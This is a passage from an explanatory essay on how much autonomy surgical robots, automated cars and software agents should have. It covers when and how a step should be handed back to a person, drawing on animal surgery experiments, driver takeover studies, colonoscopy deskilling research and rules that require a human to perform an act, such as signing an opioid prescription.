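| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies and carries out the chosen one | Selects or approves a strategy |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises, as a senior doctor supervises a trainee |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs the entire operation | Nothing |

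On this scale, surgeons hand over physical contact with the patient to the robot at Level 2, but medical decisions only at Level 4.

Few hospital robots have got even that far. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, reviewed the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. Of the 49 they found, 42 were at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Their scale starts at 1, so their Level 1 includes robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements, which the 2017 scale puts at Level 0.

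The count ends in December 2023, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, still uses its percentages. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a similar situation in September 2026.

The seven exceptions matter more here than the 42 because several of them cut into patients. TSolution One mills bone for knee and hip replacements while the surgeon watches. ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles from the scalp and adjusts when the patient moves. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a jet of water after the doctor completes a treatment map. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it says every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description doesn't seem to fit TSolution One, which mills bone by itself.

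Reviewers also disagree about the levels. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3, whereas *Surgery 4.0*, a review from August 2026, puts bone milling at Level 4. They probably disagree because there is a second version of the scale, which Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) describe in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*. In that version, a robot reaches Level 4 by carrying out a complete procedure on a plan that a human approved, while the 2017 version requires it to make medical decisions. A patient would therefore learn more from a list of who performs each step than from a level.

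### Four ways to divide an operation

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that divides autonomy into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. These categories are close to the four classes of Parasuraman and colleagues, but monitoring is a separate category.

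| Phase | da Vinci | Mako | Bone-milling robot | Radiosurgery and laser eye surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate a plan | Surgeon | Surgeon, with software | Software, from the patient's anatomy | Clinician, with software |
| Select it | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon | Clinician |
| Execute it | Surgeon, whose movements the instruments copy | Surgeon moves the tool and the robot enforces a boundary | Robot | Machine |
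| Monitor it | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot | Surgeon | Clinician |

Da Vinci, the most familiar surgical robot, leaves every decision and every movement to the surgeon, who sits at a console.

Mako, a robotic arm for knee and hip replacements, reverses the approval arrangement, in which a machine acts and a person can block it. The surgeon pushes the cutting tool through the bone, and the arm stops it at the edge of the planned region. Yang and colleagues put such boundaries, which engineers call virtual fixtures, at Level 1. A boundary can stop a slip of the hand faster than any onlooker could. But it can't detect a bad plan, and if the software has matched the scan to the wrong spot on the bone, the arm will enforce the wrong boundary.

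In some treatments, a machine performs the critical act and people do most of the work around it. With a bone-milling robot, the surgeon approves the plan and matches it to the patient's actual bone, and the robot then does all the cutting. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. In radiosurgery, a machine such as CyberKnife delivers a planned dose of radiation to a tumor in the brain or spine.

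The usual reason for using a surgical robot is precision. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery*, a 2023 review, reports that ROBODOC, the forerunner of TSolution One, was more effective than human hands at hollowing out the thigh bone for a hip replacement. It also describes a robot that aimed needles for brain biopsies in 1985, a task in which hand tremor causes errors. A short history in a review isn't strong evidence about how patients fared, but it would make little sense to have a surgeon steer an eye laser by hand just to keep a human involved.

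Radiosurgery also shows that contact is a poor measure of danger. Its radiation beam can destroy healthy brain tissue even though no instrument touches the target, while a stethoscope touches the patient without that risk.

A person who touches the patient is not always in charge. Mona Lisa, a biopsy robot that Lee and colleagues put at Level 3, proposes a plan and automatically positions a needle guide and a stopper. When a doctor pushes a needle through that guide, the robot has already set where the needle goes and how deep. The doctor's role is similar to that of a user who makes only the last click on a web form that an agent has filled in.

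### Sewing a pig's bowel

Bone, the skull and a docked eye all hold still for a machine. Bowel doesn't, which is why Saeidi and colleagues chose it to test the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR). The robot sewed together two open ends of small bowel, an operation called an anastomosis, through small openings in the abdomen. In live pigs, the work went like this:

1. A surgeon placed the ports, cut a loop of bowel and hung the two ends in position with temporary stitches. The team put markers on the corners of the tissue for STAR's camera to follow.
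2. The operator asked for a plan. STAR waited for a pause in the pig's breathing, imaged the bowel and proposed where the stitches should go.
3. The operator approved a plan and fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch.
4. STAR moved to each stitch, and the operator approved the firing of the needle. An assistant cleared the loose thread before STAR pulled it tight.
5. If a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the tool's position on a screen and had STAR repeat it.
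6. If the bowel had moved more than 3 mm, STAR suggested a new plan.

Afterward the team closed the abdomen by hand. The whole procedure took about four hours, and STAR's part took about one.

The researchers also compared STAR with surgeons on artificial bowel, which allowed the researchers to control the conditions. In the table, a correction is an extra attempt at placing the needle. Surgeons made their own corrections, while STAR needed its operator to make them.

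| Who sewed | Tissue | Corrections per stitch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Artificial bowel, 5 samples | 0.17 | 55 minutes |
| Surgeons by hand | Artificial bowel, 4 samples | 1.03 | 51 minutes |
| Surgeons with da Vinci | Artificial bowel, 4 samples | 0.44 | 32 minutes |
| STAR | 4 live pigs | 0.34 | 62 minutes |
| Surgeon by hand | 1 live pig | 0.43 | 26 minutes |

On artificial bowel, STAR placed 83% of stitches correctly at the first attempt and spaced them more evenly than the surgeons did. In live pigs the figure fell to 66%, because 29 of the 86 stitches needed the operator's help. The researchers attribute this to differences in the animals' size, leaking gas, swollen tissue and bending tools, among other things. In the comparison pig, the surgeon placed 57% of 21 stitches correctly at the first attempt, but one pig is too few to show that STAR was better.

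A week later, the researchers tested how much pressure each join could hold, up to a limit of 1.2 psi. The surgeon's join and two of STAR's reached the limit. STAR's other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12 psi. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons on leaks, which seems to overstate these results.

People intervened often, but mostly without touching the bowel. They judged whether the needle was in the right place, and even after a missed stitch, the operator corrected the position and STAR did the sewing.

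### Clipping a gallbladder outside the body

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated more of the work. Its system learned from demonstrations and, unlike STAR, needed no markers on the tissue. One of its two parts uses camera images to generate instructions in ordinary language, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and the other turns each instruction into movement.

According to the *SRT-H* project's web page (2025), the team collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, a person deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover. After this training, the clip applier headed for both tubes instead of one in one run, and the system corrected its path.

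Researchers tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders it hadn't seen. Periop Leader (2025) counts 17 steps in the procedure, including identifying the ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting. SRT-H completed all eight runs without human intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon would have.

Even after eight successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 31%, with 95% confidence. Long procedures also need very reliable steps, since a robot that got each of 17 steps right 99% of the time would complete only about 84% of its runs.

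The experiment covered only the clipping and cutting, on organs outside the body that didn't bleed or move with breathing. The system also performed well when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. Axel Krieger, who worked on both STAR and SRT-H, told Science Friday that the surgeon would supervise and could stop the robot and finish by hand. A supervisor might not be able to do that in time.

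### Live animals in 2026

The January 2026 thoracic review reported no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients. Robots have milled bone and performed laser eye surgery for years, but they carry out a fixed plan, so their use does not contradict the review. Learned programs have worked in live animals, however, and in 2026 one performed the steps of an operation through to the final cut.

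Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, trained a program on 849 recordings of surgeons removing the appendix from four live rabbits. The program then operated on four other rabbits, using two robot arms and an electrosurgical tool, which cuts with electric current. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked the starting position and handed over control. She also pressed a key to tell the program whether it was approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting.

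In three rabbits, the program went from the first approach to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and a safety program stopped it before the learned program could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. Earlier learned programs had done less in a live animal. Yee and colleagues cite 2025 work by Long and colleagues that covered three assisting tasks: holding tissue back, picking up gauze and placing clips.

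The surgeon chose the phases because the program was bad at recognizing them. The researchers had built a predictor to identify the phase from video, but in the live rabbits its output matched the surgeon's choice only 24.6% of the time. In earlier runs on a rabbit cadaver, it typically jumped to the final phase within 11 seconds. If nobody had overruled it, the program could have tried to cut before it had grasped the appendix.

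Surgeons did the operating in two other animal experiments that are easy to mistake for autonomous surgery. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that a senior surgeon controlled the robots from a console throughout, which makes this Level 0 on the 2017 scale. ABC News credited the robots in its headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026). In *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026), a robot held the camera in a live pig and followed the surgeons' instruments by itself.

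### Tissue that moves

People who say a machine shouldn't perform a step because it touches the body may mean several things. One is that living tissue is unpredictable. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists some reasons: organs shift as the patient breathes and the gut contracts, they change shape, they can look alike, and anatomy varies between patients.

The experiments support this. STAR needed twice as many corrections per stitch in live pigs as on artificial bowel. Yee and colleagues found that starting from a program trained on dead tissue improved prediction only when they had few live recordings. They concluded that a program for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue. These results are a reason to be cautious about SRT-H's perfect score. Breathing and the nearness of large blood vessels will probably delay autonomy in the chest, according to *The evolution of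 robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review from August 2026.

Moving tissue is therefore a reason to have a human perform the step, but only until machines can handle it reliably. STAR's developers plan to add a sensor that detects whether both layers of bowel are in the tool's jaw before the needle fires, so that the operator no longer has to check. A hospital that reserved all soft-tissue work for surgeons because tissue moves would have to revisit the rule as machines improved.

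It would also have to make exceptions already. The prostate is soft tissue, and AquaBeam has had clearance to remove it since 2017.

### Force and reaction time

An instrument pressing on tissue may need correction within milliseconds, but a person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see. The arms in the rabbit experiment could move at up to 50 mm per second, so an instrument could travel more than a centimeter before a watching surgeon began to respond.

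A person can approve a stitch but not every small adjustment the tool makes on the way. When the surgical robot STAR stitches bowel, the tissue stays still for 1.14 seconds at the end of each breath, and the needle takes half a second to pass through. A surgeon can decide beforehand where the stitch should go, while a program times the needle to the pause.

Fast corrections have to come from whoever or whatever directly controls the tool. That need not be a machine, since a surgeon working by hand also corrects quickly, by feel, without stopping to decide. The better choice depends on which of the two can sense the force.

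Surgical robots have been weaker at sensing and reacting to physical contact than one might expect. STAR couldn't measure the force at the tip of its tool because its sensor sat at the end of the robot arm, where forces from the opening in the abdomen mixed with forces from the bowel. Yee and colleagues' program used camera images and instrument positions but no force measurements, and it updated its commands only five times a second. The arms' ordinary controllers made the faster corrections.

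Surgeons at a console can lose the feel of the tissue too. Nordqvist reports that Intuitive, which makes da Vinci, announced in September 2026 that it had European clearance for force feedback on its newest model. A force sensor that helps a surgeon could also help a program, so this advantage of the human hand may not last.

For rigid targets, the need for speed already favors the machine. Mako's boundary works because the arm can stop the tool at once. If the arm first had to ask the surgeon whether she meant to cut outside the plan, the tool would cross the boundary before she answered.

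### The patient's consent

Touching someone without permission wrongs them even if it does no harm. This is a reason to ask for the patient's permission, but it doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should operate. Someone who chooses laser eye surgery agrees to let a machine reshape her cornea, and she would probably refuse a surgeon who offered to do it freehand.

Consent limits when a robot can replace a surgeon. A patient who has agreed to an operation by a particular surgeon hasn't agreed to let a robot do the cutting while that surgeon watches. She can't tell the difference under anesthetic, so the hospital should tell her beforehand which phases the machine will perform. The term "robotic surgery" is too vague for this because it covers both da Vinci, which only copies the surgeon's hand movements, and robots that mill bone by themselves.

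Giving consent is a step reserved for the patient. If consent is missing, the surgeon can't make up for it by approving the robot's plan or by performing the robot's step herself.

Patients who are awake can also change their minds halfway through a procedure, such as a blood draw. Saeidi and colleagues list Veebot, a machine for drawing blood, among existing autonomous systems, though they give no results for it. Someone with her arm in such a machine needs a way to stop it immediately. A nurse would notice if she flinched or said "wait", but a machine would need a sensor or a button. A machine that met this design requirement wouldn't need a nurse to hold the needle.

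Some patients will still want a person to perform a procedure, perhaps because they are frightened or dislike the idea of a machine. If a nurse is available and does the job about as well, that preference is a good enough reason to let the nurse do it. But some patients' preference for a person can't justify a rule for patients who would rather have the machine.

### Cuts that nobody can undo

Surgical mistakes can't be fully undone, which is a reason to give a step to whoever makes fewer errors, human or machine. The same applies to deleting files. STAR can retry a missed stitch, though this makes another hole in the bowel, and milled bone can't be put back. Surgeons have already handed bone milling and laser eye surgery to machines.

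The rabbit experiment is weak evidence that the machine is sometimes steadier than a person. Yee and colleagues measured how far each instrument strayed from the point where it entered the abdomen. Under the program's control, the error never exceeded 0.84 mm. Every reading above the 5 mm safety limit that day came while a person was controlling the arms remotely. But the program's three runs lasted barely a minute in total, and the people may have been doing more awkward work, such as getting the arms into position.

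Testing a machine on old recordings is not enough to measure its reliability. As Yee and colleagues retrained more of their program's vision model, it got slightly better at predicting what the surgeon had done in the recordings. But the share of simulated operations with a dangerous error at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%, so a hospital that chose the version with the best predictions would have chosen one of the most dangerous.

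The researchers also let the electric current for the irreversible cut flow only if the program's signal was strong enough, the program had requested the cut twice in a row, the jaw was closed, the tool was armed and the operator's safety switch allowed it. A machine could check the first four conditions, and the safety switch let a person prevent the cut without having to perform it.

Such checks are good at catching a premature cut, but they don't show whether the robot has the right piece of tissue. Mistaking the tissue is the bigger danger in gallbladder surgery, where even a steady cut through the wrong duct can injure the patient for life. SRT-H can recover from a missed grasp, but that ability wouldn't help after such a cut. The standard precaution is to confirm the "critical view of safety", which means making sure which two structures lead into the gallbladder before cutting either.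 The surgeon controlling the humanoid robots did this in both pigs.

The surgeon's judgment therefore matters most just before the cut. A prompt that highlights a duct with the question "Cut here?" would invite the same careless approval as a coding agent's permission prompts. A better design would have her mark the duct on the screen before the robot shows its choice, and would stop the operation if the two choices differ. If they match and the robot has a better record at cutting than she does, the robot should make the cut.

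## Whether the person can take over

A surgeon can mark the right duct only if she has a moment to look, a clear view of the anatomy and enough practice to recognize what she sees. Any hand-back depends on similar conditions:

1. The person has time to perform the step properly before the delay itself does harm.
2. She has enough information about what has happened so far and what the step will do.
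3. She has the skill to perform it with fewer errors than the agent and its checks would let through.

If she lacks any of these, she will make more errors, and a hand-back that seemed worthwhile may do more harm than leaving the step with the agent.

### Ten seconds to take the wheel

The best measurements of time come from cars. Level 3 on the usual scale of driving automation, set by the engineering society SAE, is conditional automation. The car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a highway, and the person behind the wheel can look away from the road but must take over on request. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, defines this person as qualified, able to operate the vehicle and receptive to such requests, all of which Level 3 assumes.

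Carmakers are still developing these cars. Volkswagen got permission for Level 3 road trials in Hefei in October, according to Vimal's *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (2026). A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover Level 3. But countries have six months from July 30 to object to the binding version, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2026).

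An older rule, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), already sets out in detail how a car must give back the wheel. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic in reach. Its name for the car's request is a transition demand, and the procedure goes like this:

1. The car detects something that it can't handle, such as roadworks, and issues the demand.
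2. It keeps driving, perhaps more slowly, and shuts off any film or game on its own screens.
3. Within 4 seconds, it makes the warning more insistent.
4. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car brings itself to a stop. It can't begin this "minimum risk manoeuvre" until at least 10 seconds after the demand, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 meters in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this maneuver, takes another 163 meters. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it. If it keeps its speed during the 10 seconds, it must issue the demand more than half a kilometer ahead.

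The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. It has to find at least two signs of this within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. That should catch a sleeping driver, but someone who is awake and thinking about something else would pass.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how long people need. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. An earlier analysis they cite covers 520 cases from the literature. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of the examples in the review are:

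| Drivers and conditions | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 s (0.97) |
| Younger, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.52 s (1.17) |
| Younger, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 s (1.79) |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 s (1.84) |

Ten seconds is well above these means, but a car that allowed only the average time would leave many people too little, because the distribution typically has a long tail of slow drivers. Simulators and real cars also give different results. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. It's unclear how well either the simulator results or the manufacturers' reports predict how an ordinary owner will respond after watching television for an hour.

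Liang and colleagues found that giving drivers more time than they need to take over improves their driving afterwards, but only up to a point. Too much extra time makes it worse, partly because people may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The researchers suggest predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes the kind of experiment that could inform such predictions. Participants in a simulator did a memory task at 100 km/h until they were asked to take over, 7 seconds before they would reach a collision ahead. Each participant did this nine times, with different tasks and amounts of traffic.

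### Driving just after a takeover

Response speed alone doesn't show how well a person can take over. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) calls takeover time "informative but incomplete" because a driver may grab the wheel quickly and then steer badly. It also warns that long, uneventful rides make people sleepy, which is why its participants sat through 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving.

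*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes earlier work in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. By the usual definition, those drivers had taken over. It also cites researchers who found that people could hardly regain stable control in some situations, and who recommended that the car stop by itself instead of asking them to take over.

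Regulation 157 sensibly makes the car responsible for what happens when the driver doesn't respond. It offers less protection against a driver who responds badly, because the automation is off once she has taken over.

### Waymo's remote assistance

Waymo's robotaxis get help from people without handing over the driving. When a car's software can't determine with confidence what to do, for example at a construction site, remote staff answer a query from the car or propose a path. According to Waymo (2024), the car evaluates this input and remains in control throughout. In a letter quoted by Futurism, the company describes the input as advice "which the system can decide to use or reject". Aurora describes a similar arrangement for its driverless trucks.

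In remote assistance, the person advises and the system decides, which reverses the roles of an approval. It also takes far less of each person's time than standing by to take over. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. One person could not be ready to drive 43 cars, but can answer requests from them if the requests are rare and the cars can wait.

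Waiting isn't always safe, though. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) argues that an incident during a shooting in Austin exposed the limits of remote supervision when a vehicle or the public needs urgent help. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey investigated seven companies and raised safety, privacy and national security concerns about remote supervision.

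How much time a person has therefore depends largely on what the machine can do while she gets ready. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argues that a process should shut down automatically if shutting it down is simple and cheap. A person can handle a failure if the process can run safely for several minutes while she works out what is wrong. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

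By this rule, most software steps are easy to hand back. A half-finished form can usually stay open until the user returns. Much of the car research is about emergencies, and *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* points out that researchers had paid little attention to transfers without time pressure. With software agents, the user's lack of information is usually a bigger problem than her reaction time.

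### Keeping track by sharing control

Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Besides knowing the current readings, they had to predict what would happen next and plan how to respond. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has had no chance to do this.

However, more awareness doesn't guarantee a better takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews studies in which drivers who knew more about their surroundings got their hands back on the wheel sooner, but didn't always make their first deliberate move sooner or drive better afterward. Mental load seemed to matter more. A person who has to read a long report before acting might do worse than one who gets only the facts needed for the step.

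Shared autonomy can avoid the catching-up altogether by keeping the person involved from the start. In one version, called blending, the machine combines her command with its own at every moment:

$$u=\alpha u_{\text{human}}+(1-\alpha)u_{\text{robot}}$$

Here *u* is the command that the robot carries out, such as a speed and direction, and α is the person's share of control, from 0 to 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, argue that α should depend on the context, including the robot's confidence in itself and in the user. The robot predicts what the person is reaching for and takes more control as its confidence in the prediction grows.

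Suppose a woman with limited hand control uses a joystick to steer a robot arm toward a mug 40 cm straight ahead. A glass stands 30 cm to the right of the mug. Her hand drifts, so she commands 10 cm per second forward and 2 cm per second to the right. The robot gives the mug a probability of 0.9 and the glass 0.1. A simple rule is to set α to 1 minus the difference between the two, which is 0.2. The robot's own command is 10 cm per second straight ahead, so the blend is:

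- forward: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 cm per second
- to the right: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 cm per second

After four seconds, the gripper is 1.6 cm off center and can probably grasp the mug. Without help, it would have been 8 cm off and missed.

Now suppose she wants the glass and steers straight at it, at 8 cm per second forward and 6 to the right. If the robot still gives the mug a probability of 0.9, perhaps because she usually picks it, her sideways speed falls from 6 to 1.2 cm per second. When the gripper draws level with the glass, the two are still 25 cm apart. She has to steer against the robot until its estimate changes. If the robot gave both objects equal probability, α would be 1 and she would get no help. Blending helps most when her goal is obvious, which may not be the case until she has nearly reached it.

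In user studies with robot arms, people generally finished faster and with less effort when the robot helped more, but they didn't always prefer it. Some would rather be slower and stay in control. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that the right amount of help can depend on the individual user.

Blending makes it hard to tell who did what. If the gripper knocks over the glass while the woman is supplying a fifth of the command and the program four-fifths, the arm has gone somewhere neither of them chose. A fixed limit like Mako's boundary is easier to interpret, since the surgeon moves the tool freely inside it. Dividing the work by phase is clearer still, because only the person or the program is in control at each moment, and a log can show which, as the recorders in Level 3 cars do. For example, the robot could bring the gripper to within 5 cm of the mug and stop, and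 the woman could then close the gripper.

When control is divided cleanly, she has to catch up at each transfer. That takes little effort when she has watched the arm move for four seconds, but a software agent's user may have hours of work to catch up on. The user and the agent also can't blend their inputs into a single click.

### Detecting polyps without AI

Even a well-informed person may have lost the skill to perform the step. Some of the most direct evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

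*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers where such a tool came into routine use. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that the same 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
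| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for other factors. But the procedures were not randomized. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, detection may vary with the season, and rates may already have been falling. All the centers were in one country.

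The endoscopists had kept performing colonoscopies themselves, and the tool only pointed out possible polyps. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, people can get worse at the part of a procedure that a machine has taken over, in this case spotting polyps, even while they keep performing the procedure.

A later trial in Norway didn't find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

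| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the experienced endoscopists got worse and three got better. The less experienced group is harder to judge because some of its members did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, in one case only 14.

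The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The Polish endoscopists examined some patients with AI and others without it in the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the tool, which hadn't measurably improved their detection.

Other studies are also more reassuring than the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues cite three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though doctors may also improve with experience over that long. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on their own than conventionally trained ones, but the study compared only six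 people.

Routine AI use may weaken a skill, but the evidence is still limited. A reserved step resembles the Polish situation more than the Norwegian one, because the agent does most of the work every day and the person occasionally has to work without it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge saw the wider problem decades before these tools existed. Her argument, in outline, is this:

1. Designers automate the tasks that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
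2. The operator now mostly watches, and takes over when something goes wrong.
3. Skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one.
4. When something has gone wrong, the process needs unusual actions, and the operator should be more skilled than average.
5. So automation makes the operator's remaining work harder while removing the practice that would prepare her for it.

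As automation improves, operators become less prepared to take over. An operator whose plant fails once in five years doesn't get the practice of one who deals with alarms all day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post, applies her observations to office workers who supervise AI agents.

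A confirmation policy can easily create the same dilemma. If it reserves only rare and difficult steps for the user, she gets the steps she never practises. If it also reserves common ones, she loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Bainbridge recommended that operators stay in practice by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator where that wasn't feasible. At one plant she knew of, the operators switched the process to manual at night unless a manager was present, so some of them evidently wanted the practice. Because a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, she recommended teaching general strategies. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for their intelligence.

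*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that designers tend to treat variation in how people work as a weakness to control through training, procedures and automation, although those measures would rarely work without people's ability to adapt. On this view, a person who only ever follows a script for the step reserved for her is losing the ability to adapt that might justify giving it to her.

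A company can also reserve some ordinary steps for employees purely as practice. Suppose the employee who pays invoices with a 0.5% error rate would rise to 0.9% if she made only the large payments, where an error loses $20,000, but would stay at 0.5% if she also paid 20 small invoices a month. With the earlier costs, and a $500 loss from an error on a small invoice, having her pay those 20 invoices costs $350 a month more than leaving them to the agent.

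| Large payments per month | Approval | Hand-back without practice | Hand-back with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $869 | $1,000 | $950 |
| 10 | $1,738 | $2,000 | $1,550 |

The practice is worth paying for with ten large payments a month but not with five, when the company should let the agent make the payments with her approval. The rarer a step is, the harder it is to justify keeping someone in practice for it, unless the loss from an error is much larger. The practice also has to exercise the right skill, since typing in 20 invoices from familiar suppliers won't teach anyone to spot a forged change of bank details.

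### Taking over at step 40

Suppose a woman asks an agent to move her online shop to a new hosting company and then goes back to serving customers. Two hours later, the agent reaches step 40, changing the domain's settings so that visitors reach the new site. Only she may do this step, because anyone who can sign in to the domain account can redirect the shop's visitors and email.

She has limited time, though the old site is still running. The agent copied the orders at step 12, and every order since then exists only on the old site. She doesn't know this, or that one mailbox failed to copy at step 23 and redirecting the email now would lose messages. As for skill, she last worked with these settings three years ago.

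A message that reads "Please update your domain settings and click Continue" leaves her to discover all of this herself. It would be easier for her if the agent dictated every keystroke, but she would be no more likely to notice a wrong address than a developer is to notice a mistake in a finished command he pastes in. Bainbridge thought it inappropriate for a computer to instruct an operator who acts only as a "transducer" and passes the instructions on to the machine, because the computer could control a more reliable device directly.

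A usable hand-back message should therefore contain:

1. the step, and why it is hers to perform
2. what the agent has already changed, and anything that failed or that it is unsure about
3. where she can check the important details without relying on the agent
4. how to tell whether the step worked, and how to reverse it
5. how long she has, and what happens if she does nothing
6. how to return control, and what the agent will do next

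For the shop, it might read like this:

> Your new shop is ready except for one last step, which should take you about ten minutes and needs to be done before 6 p.m. tomorrow. Please sign in to your domain account, which only you should have access to, and change the website address setting to the value in the welcome email from your new host. Write down the old value first so that you can restore it. Don't change the email setting yet, because the "orders" mailbox hasn't been copied. Orders placed after 2:10 p.m. today are still only on the old site and will be copied once you press "Done". Within a few hours of the change, you should see the new home page, which has a blue banner. If you do nothing, the old shop stays open.

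The agent can make this easier by planning for it. The domain change is predictable from the start, like the driver's exit on a car's route, so the agent can ask her at the beginning when she will be free. It can also finish copying the mailbox before it calls her, so that its message needs one less warning and she avoids a possible mistake during the step.

The person may not have the skill to do the step, however clear the agent's message is. If she opens the domain account and doesn't recognize anything in it, she should be able to leave the old shop running and forward the message to someone who does this work regularly.

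## Legal duties and responsibility for the act

In the United States, a doctor who electronically prescribes an opioid must by law sign the prescription herself. Unlike the shop owner, who can let anyone she trusts make the domain change, the doctor can't delegate this step, even to a better doctor. The requirement applies regardless of how often she or an agent makes mistakes.

Most laws that call for human involvement don't go that far. They make three different demands, which are easy to confuse:

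| A person must | Example | Can an agent carry out the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Perform the act | Signing a prescription for an opioid | No |
| Oversee the act | Monitoring a program that ranks job applicants | Yes, if someone can understand, override and stop it |
| Be liable for the act | Paying for goods that a purchasing program ordered | Yes, even if nobody reviewed the order |

Only a demand for performance requires the agent to hand the step back.

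### Signatures and payments

US rules on electronic prescriptions for controlled substances separate preparing a prescription from issuing it. As FindLaw reproduces the rule, the practitioner or her "agent" may enter the data, but only she may sign. (An agent in this sense is a person, such as a nurse.) eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, from the US government's online edition of its regulations, and eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* describe the procedure:

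1. A nurse enters the patient, drug, dose and other details.
2. The prescribing software shows these details to the practitioner.
3. She marks each prescription as ready to sign. If anyone then changes a required detail, she has to review the prescription and mark it again.
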